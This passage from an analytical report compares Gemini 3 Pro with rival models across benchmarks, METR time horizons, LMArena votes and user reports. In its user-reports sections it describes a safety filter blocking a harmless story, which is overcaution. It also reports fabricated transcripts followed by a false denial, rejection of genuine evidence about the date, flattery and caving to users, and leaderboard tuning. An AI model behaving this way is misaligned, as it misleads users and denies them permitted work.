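A single number also doesn't show where a model is weak. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI, below the 83% expected from its index value. Epoch AI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead of it on two tests meant to resemble paid work. On GDPval, which draws tasks from 44 occupations, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% and Gemini 3 Pro 40%. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, Sonnet 4.5 scored 2% and Gemini 3 Pro 1%.

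### ARC-AGI-2 and the cost of a puzzle

ARC Prize reports the cost of each result as well as the score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*, while GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% at $1.17. Gemini achieved its higher score at a lower cost, so extra spending cannot explain its lead. If the scores come from 120 puzzles, the size of the evaluation set in ARC Prize's own competition, the 13.5-point gap exceeds the roughly 11 points needed to rule out chance.

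Deep Think, which scored 45.1%, appears to cost far more to run. For the older ARC-AGI, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) puts its cost at "presumably" $44.26 a puzzle, against $0.49 for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think scored 87.5% there and the ordinary model 75%, a gain of 12.5 points for about 90 times the cost. That was still much cheaper than OpenAI's earlier o3-preview, which needed more than $1,000 a puzzle to reach 88%.

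The Deep Think result is also less official than the ordinary model's. ARC Prize tested a preview of Deep Think in November, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* treats entries marked "preview" as unofficial and possibly incomplete. In its results for the year, ARC Prize (2025) named Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%, as the top verified commercial model, although Deep Think's published score was higher.

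The same results include a system that another developer built on Gemini 3 Pro. It repeatedly refined its answers and reached 54%, at about $30 a puzzle.

### How long a task the model can complete

Exam questions and puzzles show little about whether a model can finish a long piece of work. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures this with a "time horizon," the length of task a model is predicted to complete 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

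METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In the version that METR published in 2026, the probability that a model completes a task that takes a human *t* hours is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *h* is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. For a model with a horizon of 3 hours 44 minutes and a β of 0.8, the formula predicts success on 74% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. The predicted success rate reaches 80% when tasks are shortened to about 40 minutes.

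The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who knew the code would often need less time.

METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its time-horizon estimates on 3 February 2026, at just under four hours. On 3 March, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake. An unnecessary penalty term had made the curves too shallow, which inflated the horizons of recent models by varying amounts. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which takes its figures directly from METR, now lists Gemini 3 Pro at 3 hours 44 minutes.

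The uncertainty is much larger than the correction. METR says its intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, which for Gemini 3 Pro would mean a range from under two hours to about seven and a half hours. The main reason is that METR has few tasks, particularly long ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, 31 of them long. METR had measured how long people took on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

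Gemini 2.5 Pro had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 2 hours 2 minutes. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, the horizons of two models must differ by a factor of about 2.7 before we can rule out chance. Gemini 3 Pro clearly improved on its predecessor, with a horizon nearly six times as long. Its lead over Sonnet 4.5 is less than twofold and could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5's figure also comes from METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable.

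Google had no lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the coding model OpenAI released the same week as Gemini 3 Pro. METR added Gemini 3 Pro and published a new estimate for OpenAI's model on the same day, using the same set of tasks. Before the March correction, the two models had the same time horizon.

This result was worse than the model's other scores had suggested. Before METR tested it, Epoch used its Capabilities Index to predict a horizon of 4.9 hours, according to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*. The same method predicted 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, two newer competitors, but METR estimated longer horizons for both than for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been better at answering hard questions than at long software tasks, which is consistent with its second-place results on Artificial Analysis's agent tests.

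The choice of tasks also matters a great deal. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to unusual machine-learning problems, gives Gemini 3 Pro a horizon of 22.3 hours (range 14.4 to 36.2) and GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, though their ranges overlap too. The claim that Gemini 3 Pro "can do four-hour tasks" is therefore meaningful only for tasks like METR's.

### Could the model have seen the questions?

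The independent results make it hard to argue that Gemini 3 Pro's lead came from memorised answers. The best evidence is FrontierMath, where it scored higher than OpenAI's models even though OpenAI was the company best placed to train on the test. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20.

AA-Omniscience is nearly as strong because Artificial Analysis released it two days before Gemini 3 Pro, too late for Google to train on it, and published only 600 of its 6,000 questions. The facts it tests were in public sources, but it is meant to measure how well models learn such facts.

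Testers can also look for cheating by comparing scores on public and private questions, since a model that had memorised the public set should do noticeably better on it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a mean difference of 0.2 points across 86 models in October 2026. METR publishes about 15% of its tasks, and most models' horizons change by no more than 5% to 10% when it leaves those out. These checks are reassuring about the two tests, but they don't cover SWE-bench Verified or GPQA Diamond, whose questions are all public.

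Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. ARC Prize publishes practice puzzles in the same format as its hidden ones, and a company could generate thousands more. A model trained on these would learn a real skill, but perhaps a narrow one, in which case its score would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar problems in general. This doubt applies to Gemini 3 Pro's jump on ARC-AGI-2 but not to its knowledge score.

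A test is harder to prepare for when its material is new and its form is unfamiliar. CritPt contains 71 previously unpublished, research-level physics challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.1% on it, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The same model answered more than 90% of GPQA Diamond's science questions correctly.

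## How users ranked it in votes and daily use

Benchmarks need questions with checkable answers, but much of what people ask a chatbot, such as help with an awkward letter or a holiday plan, has no single right answer. The obvious way to compare models on such requests is to ask people which response they prefer. LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, has its visitors vote this way. Google based its claim to have led with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the site's results.

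### From votes to a rating

As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, calling a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

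According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), LMArena discards votes from conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, votes on most copies of very common prompts, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

A simple count of wins would favour models that had faced weak opponents. LMArena instead gives every model a rating and adjusts all the ratings together until they predict the recorded votes as closely as possible. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. On LMArena's chess-like scale, and leaving ties aside, the probability that model A beats model B is

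1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. With a 50-point lead for A, the power of ten is 10^(−0.125), or 0.75, and A should win 1/1.75 of the votes, which is 57%. Two models don't have to meet for the formula to compare them. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should beat C 64% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass 1500, but that threshold has no meaning of its own. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

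### First place on launch day

Gemini 3 Pro entered the text leaderboard with a rating of 1501. It also took first place in vision, where users ask about images, and in web development, where Pichai gave its rating as 1487. The leads that VentureBeat reported correspond to these predicted shares of the vote:

| Leaderboard | Gemini 3 Pro compared with | Lead in points | Predicted share of votes |
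|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Grok 4.1 Thinking (1484) | 17 | 52% |
| Text | Grok 4.1 (1465) | 36 | 55% |
| Text | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1451) | 50 | 57% |
| Vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 60% |
| Web development | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 280 | 83% |

In text, voters would have preferred Gemini 3 Pro to its closest rival 52.4% of the time, and it would take about 1,600 direct votes between the two to distinguish that from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro should still win 43% of the time against the new model, which beat it on all 20 of Google's benchmarks. On an easy request, both models may do well, and voters then choose by taste.

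The web development result is much more lopsided. Voters there compare working pages, and a page that looks wrong or doesn't load is easy to spot. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, every model is told to act as an expert programmer and designer, build whatever the user asks for as a self-contained component, and expect a $1 million tip for good work. The 280-point gain doesn't match the October leaderboard, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1402, only 85 points below the new model's rating. This is probably because LMArena moved the leaderboard to a new system on 12 November, so ratings from before and after that date are not comparable.

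GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, was missing from all three leaderboards on launch day, 18 November, so Google took its first places over Grok 4.1, Claude and the older GPT-5. Arena added GPT-5.1 to text on 19 November, to web development on 21 November and to vision on 4 December. The omission made no difference to the text result in the end, because the better of two GPT-5.1 versions ranked only eighth by early January.

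### Do votes reward style?

People may vote for an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or friendly. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate these effects from the quality of the content. They added style to the Bradley-Terry model as if it were another competitor with a strength of its own. For length alone, the probability that A wins becomes

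1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ*z*)))

Here β is each model's strength, *z* is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ is the advantage that length brings. Dividing by the combined length makes the same difference count for less when the answers are longer. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a *z* of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

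Length affected votes far more than any other style feature. Once Li and colleagues controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emotional tone and emoji to the controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

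Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1501 probably already includes style control, the correction for length and formatting. In August 2025 Arena announced that its search leaderboard would use the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for the time being, which implies that style control was the default on its other leaderboards. Some answers are longer because they explain more, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate length from substance. It also cannot detect when an answer politely agrees with a user's mistake.

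The mix of prompts also affects the ranking. Arena classes about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level, so the overall rating mostly reflects everyday requests. In early January 2026, LMArena ranked Gemini 3 Pro first overall, but first in only two of seven narrower categories and second to fourth in the others. Grok 4.1 Thinking was second overall but outside the top three in every category. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, was 16th overall but first in one category. The overall winner may not be the best choice for specialised work, so the ranking in the closest category is more useful there.

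### Testing in private

A company can also tune a model to voters' preferences. In April 2025, after people questioned Llama 4's high rating, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was customised for human preference. In the same statement, LMArena promised to tighten its rules (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a broader problem. LMArena let companies test unreleased models under code names and choose which one to release. The paper counted 27 such models from Meta and ten from Google, mostly versions of Gemini, between January and March 2025. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they published their methods and used the live site to test the effect of choosing among several models.

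A company that tests many versions of a model and picks the highest rating will tend to get a better score even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way, a standard error of roughly 10. At that precision, the best of ten identical models would be rated about 15 points too high on average, which is nearly as much as Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Grok 4.1 Thinking.

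LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. By its calculation, a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It objects in particular to a simulated gain of 100 points, because the result depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions would differ. LMArena has a good case here, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another, though more versions should produce a larger gain.

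LMArena also said that every developer could test privately, as far as capacity allowed, and that the two ratings of Cohere's model were within the expected margin of error. The second point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because choosing the best of several scores takes advantage of random differences within that margin.

Gemini 3 Pro's launch rating of 1501 came from votes cast before its release, according to VentureBeat. Google continued to test models on LMArena before releasing them. TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena* reports that it was testing two, called Fierce Falcon and Ghost Falcon, in December. Gemini 3 Pro still held first place in January after weeks of public voting, so luck does not explain its rank, though it may have added a few points to the launch rating. LMArena now marks ratings from pre-release votes "preliminary" until enough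 new votes arrive.

New votes cannot remove the effect of training a model to suit LMArena's voters. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data, about as much as OpenAI. They also found that a small model won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test when 70% of its training mixture was Arena data, compared with 23.5% when none was. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with human voters. LMArena also sees helping companies find the version people like best as a benefit of the site. That view is reasonable if the rating is meant to measure what people like, but less so if readers treat it as a measure of general ability, as many did in November.

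### Reports from daily use

People usually vote after a very short exchange. In the data Chiang and colleagues published, the average conversation had 1.3 turns. People who use a model for hours, or who check its answers afterwards, notice things that these voters miss.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of user reports in a review of the model, *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. Mowshowitz made it the default choice for most technical questions outside coding and thought it was the model most likely to give the right answer. One user asked three chatbots to cross-reference dozens of pages from an obscure video-game wiki. Claude timed out, ChatGPT made things up, and Gemini gave the correct answer within seconds.

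Mowshowitz considered invented facts the central problem, which fits the 88% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis measured. One user asked for a transcript of an audio file and got an entirely fictional conversation. When the user challenged it, the model replied that it could not read audio files.

The most careful comparison in the review came from Elicit, which makes a research tool for scientific papers. On its internal test of questions about papers, Gemini 3 Pro got about 95% right, against 90% for Elicit's existing system. Counting only right answers would miss two weaknesses. In 6% of cases, Gemini wrongly reported that a paper did not contain the answer, an error the existing system never made. It also tended to omit complicating details. When asked about hydrocortisone for septic shock, it mentioned two major trials that disagree but did not explain why they differed.

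Several users also had trouble convincing the model of the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, told it the year was 2025 and showed it news articles and images as proof. It dismissed them as AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed giveaways. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off, and the model accepted the date once it was on.

Gemini 3's knowledge ends in January 2025, which explains why it would be unsure of the date but not why it would reject evidence. Another user saw it treat even its own search results as doubtful. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked it to edit a factual draft. Its summarised reasoning treated the draft as fiction set in the future, but it returned the edits without mentioning this. She suspected that Google had trained the model on so many test-like exercises that it took ordinary requests for tests. Her guess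 would fit a model that does better on exams than in conversation.

### Flattery and regressions

Google had promised that Gemini 3 would flatter users less and, in The Decoder's summary, give concise, direct answers that offer insight instead of clichés and compliments. Many users found it terse, and one who consulted it about his son's cancer treatment praised it for telling him when he was wrong. But others reported that it called a hobbyist's code "world class" and, in a conversation about consciousness, first denied being conscious and then claimed that Google had tortured it in training. Mowshowitz also found that it tended to say whatever the user seemed to want.

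These accounts are compatible, because a model can stop flattering users and still abandon a correct answer when they object. Google seems to have had more success in reducing the flattery than in getting the model to stand by correct answers.

Some developers thought the model had become worse. *Feedback* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum from 5 December, compared it unfavourably with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer complained that the model treated any criticism of a design as an order to write new code and lost track of the project's rules over a long session. The developer also said that a safety filter had blocked a harmless Sherlock Holmes story about a 19-year-old flower seller. One person who replied agreed, while another said they had less trouble with Gemini than with other models.

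The complaint is consistent with the new model's higher scores. On tests like SWE-bench Verified, a model succeeds by fixing the reported bug immediately. The developer wanted to discuss the options first, which these tests don't score.

These reports don't show how common any problem was. People are more likely to post about a strange or brilliant answer than an ordinary one, and a model that argued about the date in one conversation out of a thousand would still have produced plenty of screenshots. The people Mowshowitz quotes also follow AI closely, and several had early access. LMArena's voters are self-selected too, but the site records their votes on ordinary answers as well as memorable ones. However, voters may not check the facts, so an answer that confidently states something false can win.

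## How long the lead lasted

Gemini 3 Pro held first place outright on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index for a little over three weeks. It led for longer on some other measures and never led on two. The table shows when Google held first place between the launch and the end of February 2026.

| Measure | Google first from | Google loses first place | Google first again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 18 November 2025 | Shared from December, lost in January | 19 February 2026 |
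| LMArena, text | 18 November 2025 | Between early January and late February | Not by late February |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 18 November 2025 | 24 November (ordinary mode) or 11 December (Deep Think) | February 2026 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 18 November 2025 | No loss by late February | |
| SWE-bench Verified | Never | | |
| METR time horizon | Never | | |

### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, six days after Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives the model 70 points on the index, level with GPT-5.1 and three behind Gemini 3 Pro, but it took first place on Terminal-Bench Hard, with 44%. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 37.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode. If both scores come from 120 puzzles, this 6.5-point gap could be due to chance, since ruling that out would take a gap of about 12 points. Google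 may therefore not have lost its lead on ARC-AGI-2 in those six days.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after Altman's "code red". It tied Gemini 3 Pro at 73 points on the index, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. It scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That is far above the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro but only eight points above Deep Think, a gap that could again be due to chance.

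Results on other benchmarks were mixed. GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on the main set of FrontierMath, solving about seven more problems than Gemini 3 Pro. On the harder Tier 4, Gemini 3 Pro solved nine problems and GPT-5.2 solved seven. Gemini 3 Pro also stayed slightly ahead on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, and on Video-MMMU, which tests what a model can learn from videos.

In January, Google lost its share of first place without any company releasing a better model, because Artificial Analysis replaced three of the ten tests in its index. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports scores of 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro under the new version. Opus 4.5 had been three points behind Gemini 3 Pro and was now one point ahead. One of the discarded tests was LiveCodeBench, which Gemini 3 Pro had led at launch. The new version also gave a quarter of the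 weight to agentic tasks, where Gemini was weaker. The Decoder called the result a three-way tie, which is fair given that the spread is only two points and depends on the choice of tests.

### February 2026

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February and took first place from GPT-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026). Two weeks later, Google regained first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57, against 53 for Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in six of the ten tests.

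This lead was a point wider than November's, and extra computation does not seem to explain it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the model used about 57 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 58 million for Opus 4.6 and 130 million for GPT-5.2. At Google's prices the run cost $892, less than half the cost of running either rival.

The lead on ARC-AGI-2 changed twice in the same month. Opus 4.6 reached the mid-60s, and then Google's upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%. The ordinary Gemini model had risen from 31% to 77% in three months, while its cost per puzzle rose by about 15 cents. Mowshowitz explains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the new Deep Think is a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google's two scores are not independent.

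Gemini 3 Pro's lead on LMArena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by user votes, lasted longer than its lead on the index. It was still first in early January, seven weeks after its release. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed in rankings of user preference when it came out. Google had therefore probably lost the text lead by then, and the new model did not regain it.

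Google held its second lead on the index alone for about two weeks, then shared first place for about seven more, until GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Both ended up level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. A copy of the index from 7 June, in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), lists GPT-5.5 at 60.2, Opus 4.7 at 57.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2 and GPT-5.4 at 56.8.

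### Coding and knowledge

On SWE-bench Verified, Google went from a near-tie to a small deficit. TypingMind's *GPT-5.2 vs Claude Opus 4.5 vs Gemini 3 Pro* lists 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. Google had reported 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. As with the launch table, a gap must be about five points to rule out chance, and Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is 4.7. When Epoch AI ran the test itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%, a difference of 15 tasks. Each gap is inconclusive alone, but all of them favour Google's rivals.

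The order was different on other coding tests. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Index, which in December averaged LiveCodeBench, SciCode and Terminal-Bench Hard. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied at 62 on this index, ahead of Opus 4.5 at 60, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Opus 4.5 was better at command-line work, but Gemini 3 Pro made up for it on competition problems and scientific programming. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Coding Index outright and also led Terminal-Bench Hard, with 54%.

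However, Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed some rivals on longer and less tidy work. It scored 9% on MirrorCode, another software test that Epoch AI tracks, while Opus 4.6 scored 33%. On GDPval-AA, which tests office tasks such as preparing presentations, it ranked behind four other models, including GLM-5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Aldo Cortesi, one of the users Mowshowitz quotes, spent five hours coding with it and found it worse than Claude or OpenAI's Codex at planning and writing code. Another user compared it to "a genius who struggles with office work". Two users are thin evidence, but their complaints match the GDPval-AA result.

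Gemini 3 Pro never held first place on METR's time horizon either. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and often takes longer. It took 25 days after release to publish a result for Opus 4.5 and 11 weeks for Gemini 3 Pro. By then, Opus 4.5 was already on the chart with a longer horizon. Faster testing would hardly have helped Google, because Gemini 3 Pro's horizon only matched that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

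Google's lead in factual knowledge lasted longer. On the AA-Omniscience index, Opus 4.5 scored 10 to Gemini 3 Pro's 13, but it answered 43% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points less than Gemini. Opus 4.6 also finished second in February. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored about 30, 17 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

That gain came almost entirely from giving fewer wrong answers, not from knowing more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same accuracy as its predecessor, 53%, but its hallucination rate fell from 88% to 50%. Out of 100 questions, it would still get 53 right but get about 24 wrong instead of 41. Google had fixed much of the worst weakness independent testers found at launch without losing the model's main strength. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short facts, Epoch AI measured 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Opus 4.6.

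### How large the gaps were

Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can be compared across years, unlike those from Artificial Analysis, which keeps changing its tests. By November 2026, the highest Epoch score for any model was 173. Gemini 3 Pro had 153, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had 156, and OpenAI's release of 11 December 2025 had 157. OpenAI released both GPT-5.2 and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro that day. The 157 is probably the Pro version's score, because in September 2026 the standard version had scored almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

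How much a gap changes a model's percentage score depends on the benchmark. The best model a year after Gemini 3 Pro was 20 points ahead of it. A gain of that size would raise a model's score from 50% to 83% on WeirdML and to more than 98% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

Epoch AI also published 90% intervals for its estimates, from data dated 1 September 2026. If the errors in two estimates are independent, the gap between them exceeds their combined uncertainty when it is larger than the square root of the sum of the intervals' squared half-widths.

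| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro over Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 over Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro over Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Only Google's lead over GPT-5.1 clearly exceeds the error bars, and its lead over Opus 4.5 is borderline. The models took many of the same tests, so some of their errors may cancel out, and a slightly smaller gap may be enough to be statistically significant. That might make the lead over Opus 4.5 significant, but not the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro or the one between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch's data therefore don't show that OpenAI's ordinary model passed Google in December, or whether Google or Anthropic was ahead in late February.

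The November jump also looks less exceptional on Epoch's index. The records set by reasoning models rise in a nearly straight line, and that trend line was at about 154 on the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The model's record score was one point lower, roughly in line with the trend. GPT-5.2 Pro took the record 23 days later, and no Google model had set another by mid-August 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third on Epoch's index at its release, even though it led Artificial Analysis's index by four points.

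### Google's standing in late 2026

After Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google released no proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class for seven months. Pichai had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it had not appeared by early September, when Google's best model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) again ranked Google among the top three laboratories. By then the index had become so much harder that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had led it with 57 in February, scored 30. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October with 59, and had the top score in factual knowledge but not in coding, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led by only one or two points, according to 虎嗅网, and Google had opened it only to selected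 users. On 18 November, Gemini 4 Neon scored two points more than Carbon had in October but ranked third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

In the year after the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Google was therefore alone at the top of that index for about eight weeks at most, in three separate spells. VentureBeat's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro, retaking AI crown* had already described the first spell as brief. "Reclaimed the frontier" is accurate if it means Google rejoined a small group of companies that trade first place, but not if it means a lasting lead. Google's place in that group was not secure either. It ranked tenth in September, though the rank exaggerates how far it had fallen. On Epoch AI's scale, Google's best model in mid-August was 5.4 points behind the leader,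 or less than five months of progress at the usual rate. Google's lead over GPT-5.1 the previous November had been equal to about three months of progress.

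## Gemini 3 Flash and the price of frontier performance

By mid-December 2025, OpenAI had matched Gemini 3 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, but Google could still compete on price. On 17 December it released Gemini 3 Flash, which cost a quarter as much per token as Gemini 3 Pro and scored 71 on the index, two points below both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) calls the model the most intelligent in its price range. Google also made it the default in the Gemini app, including for free users.

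### How a small model gets close to a large one

A smaller model applies fewer parameters to each token, so it needs less computation and usually runs faster and costs less. It also tends to store less knowledge and do worse on hard problems. Google has not published Flash's size, but Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote that Flash rivals "much larger frontier models".

Google disclosed little about how it made the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the document for Pro for the architecture and training data. Flash takes the same kinds of input as Pro and has the same limits on length.

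The likely method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. In ordinary training, a model reads "The capital of Australia is" and learns only that the next word is "Canberra". In distillation, it also learns what probability the large model gave to every other word, such as a little for "Sydney" and almost none for "banana". Training then minimises

−Σ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

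where *q*(*v*) is the large model's probability for token *v*, *p*(*v*) is the small model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In ordinary training, *q* is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. The extra information lets the small model learn more from the same text.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said on the Latent Space podcast that distillation brings a small model very close to the performance of Google's largest. He said that for several generations, the new Flash had matched or beaten the previous Pro. The Gemini 3 Flash model card does not mention distillation, but it is fairly safe to infer that Google used it.

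Developers can also choose how much Flash reasons before it answers. Tessl (2025) lists four thinking levels, from minimal to high, which is more than Gemini 3 Pro offers. Kilpatrick wrote that even at its lowest level, Flash often beats earlier Flash models at their highest. More thinking costs more because Google bills the intermediate steps as output. A developer who picks a low level to save money shouldn't expect the scores Flash gets at a high level.

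### Flash and Pro on the same tests

Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* gives the company's own scores, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* lists results for both models.

| Test | Figures from | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Google | 37.5% | 33.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Google | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | 93% | 89% |
| MMMU-Pro | Google | 81.0% | 81.2% |
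| SWE-bench Verified | Google | 76.2% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | 73% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Epoch AI | 31% | 34% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | Epoch AI | 38% | 36% |
| Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 153 | 152 |

Surprisingly, the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software. Flash's lead in Google's figures is nine tasks out of 500, but ruling out chance would take a lead of roughly 26. Epoch measured a lead of about ten tasks, which is also inconclusive and comes from the same set of tasks. The Decoder also points out that Flash still scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

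SWE-bench Pro gives better evidence that Flash was the stronger coder. Google reported 43.3% for Gemini 3 Pro on that test in February 2026, and *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports 49.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The 6.3-point gap is larger than the roughly five points needed to rule out chance on a test of 731 tasks. However, Google published the two scores five months apart and may have changed its test set-up in between.

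Kilo's *Gemini 3 Flash Outperforms Gemini 3 Pro in Coding Tests* reaches the same conclusion, with average scores of 90% for Flash and 84.7% for Pro. Kilo sells a coding tool and used only three tasks, so its result adds little evidence.

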